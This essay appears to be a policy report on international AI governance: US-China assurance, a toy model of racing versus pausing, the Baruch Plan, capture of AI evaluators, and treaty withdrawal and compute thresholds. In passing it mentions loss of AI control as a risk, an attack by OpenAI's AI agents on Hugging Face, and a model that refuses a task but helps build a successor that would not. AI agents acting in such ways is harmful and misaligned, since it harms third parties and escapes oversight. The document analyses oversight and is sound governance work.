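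The *type shift* problem is that the people making decisions change. A president may sincerely intend to show restraint, but China has to consider who the next president will be and how sudden power might change the present one.

Many familiar signals of good faith fail. A government can make a sacrifice in advance to show that it means what it says, but an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from looking harmless until it is ready to act. A public promise puts a leader's reputation at risk, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefits.

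Patell and Guest think conditional costs are more promising. The United States could put assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its commitment. The assets would have to be worth more than what it could gain by breaking the commitment, a condition that would be hard to meet if the gain were world domination.

More ambitiously, the United States could try to make the forbidden action impossible. For example, American developers could train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. No developer can yet make a model refuse anything reliably. China would also have to check that the training had worked, that nobody had reversed it, and that there were no secret models without it. Even then, a model that refused to help design a weapon against China might still help build a successor that would agree to do so.

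The paper concludes that restraint is very hard to demonstrate if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It becomes easier if China doubts that such power is possible, or expects to catch up, because the assurance then has to last only until the situation changes. A belief that the lead is temporary therefore gives the leader a reason to offer a bargain and lets the other side rely on a promise that may not last forever.

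### Racing or agreeing: an example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a leading country can either race its rival to superintelligence or sign an agreement under which both hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 to it and losing is worth -50, and it has a 60% chance of winning. Without any disaster, racing is worth

0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 50 = 40.

The race also carries a 10% risk of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, which would cost 200 whoever was ahead. Racing is then worth

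0.9 × 40 - 0.1 × 200 = 16.

The agreement is worth 30 if the rival keeps it and -60 if the rival cheats undetected. If the leader thinks there is a 20% chance of undetected cheating, the agreement is worth

0.8 × 30 - 0.2 × 60 = 12,

and the leader refuses it. At a 10% chance the agreement is worth 21, and the leader signs. The decision changes at about 15.6%, so better verification matters most to a country that is near that point.

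Now suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 43 to the leader, while an agreement that nobody breaks is worth only 30, so the leader refuses the agreement even if verification is perfect.

The rival's position is the opposite of the leader's. If both countries have the same payoffs, and the rival's chance of winning is one minus the leader's, they value the race as follows.

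| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the rival | Value to each of an agreement that both keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 60% | 16 | -11 | 30 |
| 80% | 43 | -38 | 30 |

As the gap widens, the rival wants an agreement more and the leader wants it less. This fits Ikenberry's account of the weaker side well, but seems to contradict his expectation that states strike bargains when one is far ahead. He assumes the leader's advantage will fade, and the table leaves out that premise.

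Putting the premise back changes the result. Suppose the loser will catch up after some years, so that winning is worth only 60. With an 80% chance of winning, racing is now worth

0.9 × (0.8 × 60 - 0.2 × 50) - 20 = 14.2,

and the leader prefers the agreement again, even with a 15% chance of undetected cheating. The example therefore doesn't refute Ikenberry. It does show how much of his argument depends on this one premise, which is also the premise that people disagree about most in AI.

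The table is also based on an agreement that treats both countries equally, but Ikenberry does not assume equal treatment. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the prize is again worth 100, an agreement worth 45 to the leader and 15 to the rival would leave both better off than racing. A strong leader can ask for such unequal terms, which is what lock-in means in practice.

Unequal terms work only if the two countries roughly agree on who is ahead. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each values the race at 43, so together they would want more than 86 from an agreement that has only 60 to divide. This is a serious danger in AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals can easily reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

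A greater fear of disaster could make a leading power willing to negotiate again. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, raising the risk of disaster from 10% to 15% lowers the value of racing from 43 to 29.5, just below the value of a perfectly kept agreement. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger in this race, in addition to the older dangers of war and being overtaken. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If American officials came to believe both claims, they would have more reason to sign an agreement and less reason to expect China to cheat.

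### How long an agreement could last

The example treats the chance of cheating as fixed, but it could rise during the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by two rival countries. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts its research makes faster progress if it does so late than if it does so early. The other country then has less time to detect the cheating and respond.

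In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind. At first it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but after two years of the pause it would need only 5.7. Deterring the follower takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but even the longest pause is well short of the five years in "Plan A", a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test.

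In the table above, a close race between the two countries made the leader readier to sign, but Gan's model suggests that it would also make the agreement harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this kind of choice in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and some of its leaders did not expect that to last. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, argued that nobody could hide nuclear knowledge for long because it concerned facts of nature. His case was stronger than he knew, because Soviet spies had already taken information from the laboratory at Los Alamos.

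In March 1946 a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear plants, inspect for secret work and license peaceful uses. Robert Oppenheimer, the report's main author, wanted the authority to do advanced research itself, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a threat. The report left out punishments because the committee did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

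President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would begin to destroy its own bombs only after the system of control was in place.

Baruch made his proposal on 14 June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. The delegates of Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico announced their governments' approval of the American proposals the same day, according to Soviet press coverage reported by Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The Soviet government could therefore expect to be outvoted if it had no veto.

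The UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) wrote in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and said the plan violated the UN Charter. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

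Soviet documents make it doubtful that milder terms would have had a chance, though some historians think they might have, and Oppenheimer called the American plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection under the Security Council, after a Soviet scientist warned that the government appeared to oppose any kind of control. But forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American ones.

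The case shows that a huge lead and an expectation of losing it are not enough for a bargain. Over the same few years, the United States failed to reach a bargain with the Soviet Union but reached one with Western Europe. Unlike the Soviet Union, the Western European countries were democracies and wanted American protection. Because these two differences went together, we cannot tell from the comparison which mattered more. China resembles the Soviet Union in both respects.

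The dispute over who should go first may be easier to solve for AI. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so whichever side moved first would have been exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States stayed armed, or the United States would have had to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. The United States and China both have large AI programmes, so they could move in matching steps. For example, each could place another tenth of its advanced chips under inspection every month, and stop if the other fell behind. Neither would then risk more than about a month's worth of concessions.

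## Autonomy from special interests

A common institution has autonomy from special interests when no single firm, group or government can steer its decisions to serve private ends. The strongest member may have extra influence, but not control. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would want to know whose interests they served. Ikenberry's own writing supports this element less than the other three.

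An AI body could depend too heavily on its member governments, which pay for it and can remove its head. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. The United States paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty while the Bush administration was moving towards war. The members dismissed him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then he had a successor.

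A body could also depend on the companies it oversees for things they can refuse to supply, such as access to unreleased models. Or it could depend on experts who move between companies and regulators. An inspector who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to be lenient with it, and one who has just left a company may still own its shares.

### How capture would work

Capture is easiest where the regulated companies know far more than the regulator. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry, up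 from about 20% two decades earlier. These figures predate most of the recent boom, and the spending gap has very likely widened since.

Suppose governments set up an agency with fifty staff to judge whether new models are safe. The agency has no comparable model of its own, so it asks a company for access. The company agrees, but decides which version the agency may test and for how long. The agency hires people from the industry to help it understand the results, and many of them expect to go back because the pay is much better. These hires start from the company's own tests, since writing new ones would take a year.

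When the agency's staff find something alarming, they know they could lose early access to the next model if their report is harsh. Later, when the agency drafts a binding rule, only the companies' engineers can say whether it is practical, and they recommend what their employers already do.

Nobody in this example takes a bribe, and most of the steps are sensible on their own. But such an arrangement can end badly, as it did in aviation. The American regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. It approved the plane without fully understanding software that could push the nose down. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

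### Five signs of autonomy

Outsiders rarely see capture happen, but they can check a body's funding sources, how it appoints and removes staff, its right of access, its right to publish, and its conflict-of-interest rules.

Industry funding makes a regulator dependent on industry only if the payer can stop paying. American national banks pay fees that fund the agency examining them, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot withhold its fee. But some banks could stop paying by changing regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 and paid its fees there instead. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. An AI company could similarly stop paying an evaluator if it could choose another or move its work to a more lenient country.

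A body is also more autonomous if a company cannot reject or dismiss its staff, if it can demand information rather than request it, and if nobody can block a report or delay it indefinitely. Its conflict-of-interest rules should cover shares and recent or future jobs.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two sets of agreements from late 2026 illustrate these signs. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had made a similar promise.

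Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three assess particular safety questions. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

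The evaluators are fairly independent of AI companies in their funding. METR is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group takes no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

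They do worse on staff and access. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

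Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

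The agreements differ most on publication. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October terms, under which the company cannot veto a METR report but can require redactions in certain categories. The terms for a METR assessment published three weeks later were wider.

| Agreement | What the company may remove or hold back | What the evaluator may still tell the public |
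|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, terms announced in October | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Anthropic and METR, assessment published in November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees tell it | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
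| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | What access it asked for and received, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

In November, Anthropic made heavy use of its power to redact an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in a different Anthropic report justified on balance.

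It is hard for outsiders to assess Anthropic's reason for keeping a faster research method secret, because secrecy may slow down a dangerous race but also certainly protects Anthropic's lead. METR has seen the evidence and can at least tell readers how much is missing. An international body would need the same right to see the evidence and report what is missing, and preferably a third party who could overrule the company.

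Companies can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. If Apollo found a way to switch off a model's safeguards, publishing it the next day would help attackers. But a delay could also keep a damaging finding quiet until after a product launch, so the agreement should limit the delay. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but not of OpenAI itself.

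Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to be financially independent of it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Neither set of rules covers friendship. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

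METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have published that concern.

Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The evaluators inside both companies are fairly free to reach their own conclusions, but they have much less control over what they can see and how long they can stay.

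### Companies and the laws that govern them

Companies can also influence the law before any regulator begins work. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

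These two provisions affect the risk of capture. If anyone can be an evaluator, a company can look for one that suits it, as Countrywide did with its regulator. If the government has to prove imminent danger, it needs evidence held mostly by the company. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Companies commonly draft bills, and legislators need outside technical help. Anthropic has also supported rules that other companies opposed. But the critics could respond to this draft only because someone leaked it. Publishing such drafts would let other experts correct them before a legislator adopted them.

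Campaign money works more indirectly, and the AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

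In the November 2026 midterms, the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer. The analysis also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies can buy the laws they want. It is weaker evidence about how legislators behave between elections, because a group with $100 million can make a senator cautious without defeating anyone. An international treaty would be especially vulnerable to this pressure, since the US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve one.

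### Would an independent body know enough?

A body that avoided all these ties might not understand what it was regulating. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model. On this view, regulators have to work closely with companies and accept some risk of capture.

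The objection is right that a body needs close access to a company, but it can have that access without coming under the company's control. The law could require companies to admit evaluators and to fund their work through a levy. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A levy of 0.01 per cent on a company with revenue of $50 billion would raise $5 million.

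Evaluators can also protect a company's secrets without letting the company decide their conclusions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive projects, which only the researchers directly involved may discuss. Such precautions have limits, since a body that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a part of those systems that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they failed and describes the attempt as a near miss.

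Legal access and independent pay do not guarantee that evaluators will challenge the companies they oversee. Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had both before the 2008 crisis. David Beim, a finance professor whom the bank asked to review its failures, reported in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies might reduce this problem, though they would know each company less well.

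The law also cannot easily make employees volunteer what an evaluator did not know to ask about. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". Employees who do this would need protection from dismissal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-informed evaluators may achieve little if companies ignore their findings. Even independent evaluators with access would therefore need someone to act on what they found.

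### Governments that champion their own companies

Many governments want their own AI companies to win. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes major American, Chinese and European programmes as treating AI governance mainly as industrial policy. A delegate from such a government might defend a company's interests in an international body more effectively than the company could.

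A government that promotes a domestic company's interests can be a special interest, but it isn't always one. Governments join international bodies to pursue national interests, including jobs and exports, and no such body, past or present, would meet a standard that forbade this. However, a rule that exposes everyone to a risk and mainly benefits one company's shareholders is not a public good, even if a government proposes it.

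One reasonable line separates arguing for a rule from misusing the body itself. The United States may openly argue for a compute threshold that suits American companies, and the other members can vote against it. If it used the body's inspectors to learn a Chinese company's training methods and passed those methods to an American company, it would be misusing a shared institution for its own ends.

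In the 1990s the UN's weapons inspectorate in Iraq relied heavily on staff lent by governments. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced the inspectorate with a new one whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI agency would have at least as much reason to employ its own staff, because the secrets in a data centre are very valuable to competitors as well as spies.

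### How independent the six bodies are

The UN scientific panel has the best published rules on membership. Its forty experts serve as individuals, and no company may employ more than two of them. A government can't recall an expert whose findings it dislikes. But the panel depends on the UN Secretariat for support, and therefore on money from governments, including the United States, which voted against the panel. Its main weakness is that it has no right to demand information. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, so it has little autonomy.

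The network of testing institutes is much less independent. Each institute depends on its own government for money and leadership. The British and American institutes also rely mostly on voluntary agreements for early access to models, so a company could punish a critical report by withdrawing access. The European Union is better protected because it has the legal power to request information.

An inspection agency could be the most independent of the six if it copied the IAEA's finances. Every member would pay an assessed share, so no company could cut off the budget. Compulsory inspection would also remove its need to stay on good terms with companies. But MIRI's draft gives the leading role to the United States and China, so the agency would be much more independent of Nvidia or OpenAI than of those two governments. It would also have to recruit many of its experts from the industry it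 inspected.

A joint laboratory on the CERN model would do well on autonomy, since no single member could control its votes. MAGIC would have a built-in conflict of interest, because it would build the most advanced AI in the world and also benefit from a ban on competitors. Its scientists would have a reason to call their own work safe and everyone else's dangerous. The United States had a milder version of this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. MAGIC would need a separate inspectorate with its own budget.

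The US-China dialogue and incident channel has no independence, because it has no published budget or staff of its own. A hotline can work without either. But each government would learn of many incidents from its own companies, which may prefer not to report them. A government that did learn of an incident might still withhold the warning to protect a national champion. A legal duty on companies to report incidents to their own government would help with the first problem, and a small joint technical staff might help with the second.

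China's World AI Cooperation Organization has voting rules that protect it from control by a single member, but the official account of its signing does not identify who will pay for it. If China provided most of the money as well as the headquarters in Shanghai, the other members might hesitate to outvote it even though they could. Assessed contributions, with a cap on any one country's share, would leave them much freer to use their two-thirds majority.

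## Entrenchment

Entrenched institutions are hard to change, leave or ignore. Formal entrenchment comes from an institution's rules. For example, a treaty may require a large majority for any amendment, or a year's notice before a member leaves. Practical entrenchment comes from what has developed around the institution, such as trained staff and companies whose business depends on it, and can make leaving expensive even where the rules allow it.

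Levinson (2011) argues in *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article on why powerful people obey constitutions, that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient for entrenchment in practice. The US Congress could abolish Social Security pensions with an ordinary law, but tens of millions of voters receive them, so no Congress has come close to doing so. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and could be amended only by a two-thirds vote, but Stalin's police ignored the guarantee.

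### How supporters and opponents build up

Practical entrenchment often grows through increasing returns: an arrangement becomes more valuable to its users the longer they use it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Once many typists had learned it, manufacturers had good reason to keep making it and new typists to learn it. Levinson finds the same pattern in politics, where institutions are hard to set up and people put effort into learning to work within them. If twenty governments tested AI models in one format, a government that switched to another would have to retrain its staff and could no longer compare its results with anyone else's.

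Policy feedback occurs when a policy creates groups that later defend it politically. For example, American homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income, and they and their lenders now defend that deduction. Ikenberry uses both increasing returns and policy feedback to explain why the order of 1945 lasted.

But institutions can also create their own opponents. Freer trade enriched exporters, who supported it, and put some factory workers out of work. Over several decades, enough American voters came to think open trade was hurting them that a candidate won office by attacking it. His government then weakened the institutions, giving other countries less reason to rely on them.

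A limit on AI training would probably create opponents faster than supporters. The people it protected would be spread across the world, and most would never know it had protected them, while the companies it held back would be few, rich and well aware of their losses. Some firms would profit from the limit, including those that make monitoring equipment or evaluate models, but they would be small compared with the companies that wanted to end it.

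### Why an agency might outlast a promise

Suppose the United States and China promise not to train models above a certain limit and create an agency to enforce the promise because neither trusts the other. If either country can abandon the promise, it can presumably abandon the agency too, so it isn't obvious what the agency adds. Levinson thinks scholars of politics mostly skip this question. They say that courts or central banks make promises believable, but don't explain why a government that wants to break a promise would leave the court or bank in place.

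Levinson's tentative answer is that an institution decides many questions, and nobody can predict all of its decisions. He imagines a university department split between two factions that cannot agree on any single appointment. They may still defer to a committee, because each expects some decisions to go its way and the alternative is to fight over every candidate. To overturn an appointment it lost, a faction would have to give up its future wins. Levinson does not consider the argument conclusive, since the factions could also agree on a full list of candidates at once.

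This reasoning gives little support to an agency whose only job is to stop the largest training runs. The United States and China would know from the start that nearly every order to halt would go to one of them. Such an agency would be harder to leave if it also did things they wanted, such as certifying models for sale abroad or investigating complaints about stolen models. But adding these functions would make the negotiation longer, and it could fail over more subjects.

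### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and identify the events. Kirgis (2003) explains in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that each country decides for itself whether events meet this standard, and that the treaty has no procedure for determining whether it has done so in good faith. North Korea's agreement with the IAEA was in force only while the country belonged to the treaty, so a valid withdrawal would also end its duty to admit inspectors.

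North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after questions arose about whether it was secretly producing plutonium. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, during talks with the United States. In January 2003 it revived the notice and argued that it needed to wait only one more day. Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that China blocked firm action by the Security Council both times.

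North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other parties never agreed on whether it had legally left the treaty. Ford writes in the *Fletcher Forum* that officials at treaty conferences kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk. Displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a member, and throwing it away, that its withdrawal was valid.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the right to leave the NPT is narrower than it looks. The 1963 test ban treaty let a party leave just by notifying the others. The NPT added a duty to notify the Security Council and give reasons. When Brazil complained that this limited the right to withdraw, the Soviet delegate agreed that it did. On this reading, the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. The argument is a good one, but it depends on the Council acting, which a single veto can prevent.

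France and Germany proposed stricter withdrawal terms in 2004. Under the French proposal, a country that left would return nuclear materials and equipment it had acquired from others as a member. Germany wanted to bar a country that was breaking the treaty from withdrawing. An AI agreement could copy the French idea for chips but not for knowledge, because a departing country could keep copies of its models and everything its engineers had learned.

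The speed of AI training also makes exit more dangerous. The data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in seven hours and 10^26 in 29 days. A country could therefore train a very large model within a month of inspectors leaving. A notice period would help the other parties only if inspections and the training ban continued until its last day.

Despite this weak exit clause, the NPT has lasted. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most countries would lose civilian nuclear trade if they left, and their neighbours would suspect them of starting a weapons programme. These consequences entrench the treaty in practice, although some governments, such as Libya's, stayed in and cheated. Iran could become the second country to leave. Euronews' *Iran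 MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iran's parliament was discussing withdrawal.

### American withdrawals since 2025

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them within the UN, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes both the IPCC, one of the models for the UN's AI panel, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. For UN bodies that a country cannot simply resign from, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

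Joining a treaty can be harder than leaving it, as the climate convention shows. The United States joined in 1992 after the Senate approved the treaty, which takes a two-thirds vote. To leave, the government sent a written notice, dated 27 February 2026 in the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. American courts have never settled whether a president may withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that a country leaving the convention also leaves its protocols, so one notice can end several commitments.

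Conditions on exit work only if somebody can enforce them. A country that leaves the World Health Organization (WHO) must give a year's notice and pay its debts. The United States had supplied about a fifth of the budget and owed $278 million for 2024 and 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. It refused to pay, and the debt rule did not keep it in. The WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete because of the debt, while the American health department's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* says the country formally left on 22 January 2026.

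The notice period had been more useful in 2020, when Trump first tried to leave the WHO. He lost the election before the year was up, and Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. A long notice period gives a country time to change its government and perhaps to reconsider. But a government that has already decided to abandon limits on frontier AI might not keep observing them for a whole year, so the other members would have to watch it closely throughout.

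The withdrawals continued in September 2026, when the United States left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026). A powerful country can also weaken institutions without leaving them. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body while remaining a member of the organization, and it has pressured members of the International Criminal Court, which it never joined. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) links that pressure to other countries' departures.

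The January list of withdrawals does not include the IAEA, whose inspectors supply information about Iran that the United States wants. One omission is weak evidence, but it fits Trachtenberg's view that a leading power tolerates an institution when it needs something from that institution. The United States would be less likely to withdraw from an AI body that regularly gave it information its own intelligence agencies could not get.

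### Thresholds that go out of date

If members manage to make a rule hard to change, they may find that the technology has moved past it. Anson Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would in two years take

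10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24.

A threshold of 10^26 operations, or even 10^25, would then miss it. The rule would still cover models trained with 10^26, but these would be much more capable than the ones it was written for.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The MIRI draft's stricter limit of 10^24 operations would last longer, but after about two years and seven months the same capability would need less than that. The sixfold figure is only an estimate. If the true rate were threefold, the capability would still need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

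To keep covering the same models, a threshold would have to fall by about 14% a month. This would soon conflict with the other half of the MIRI draft, which lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Those chips would need five years to perform 10^24 operations. If the training limit fell 36-fold in two years, they could reach the new limit in 50 days. To restore the five-year margin, the treaty would have to lower the allowance from sixteen chips to less than half of one, so inspectors would have to look for single computers.

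A good procedure for changing the numbers can therefore make a compute limit last longer, but not forever. The draft's ban on research into better training methods is meant to slow the sixfold improvement itself. The ban is logical, but it would be especially hard to enforce because such research needs far fewer chips than a frontier model does.

### Fixed duties, movable details

Treaty drafters have usually dealt with changing technology by putting the duty in a part of the treaty that is hard to amend and the details in a part that members can change quickly. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can adjust the size and timing of cuts to chemicals already on its lists. According to the treaty text published by Japan's industry ministry, METI, parties must receive six months' notice of a proposed adjustment. They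 must then try to reach consensus, and can vote by a two-thirds majority only as a last resort.

According to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally enters into force six months after the official notice goes out. National legislatures don't have to ratify it. A government that dislikes an adjustment can escape it only by leaving the protocol.

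In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the end of most CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, these adjustments bound all parties and took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The parties also agreed in Copenhagen to add new chemicals through a formal amendment, which did not take effect until June 1994 and bound only the countries that ratified it.

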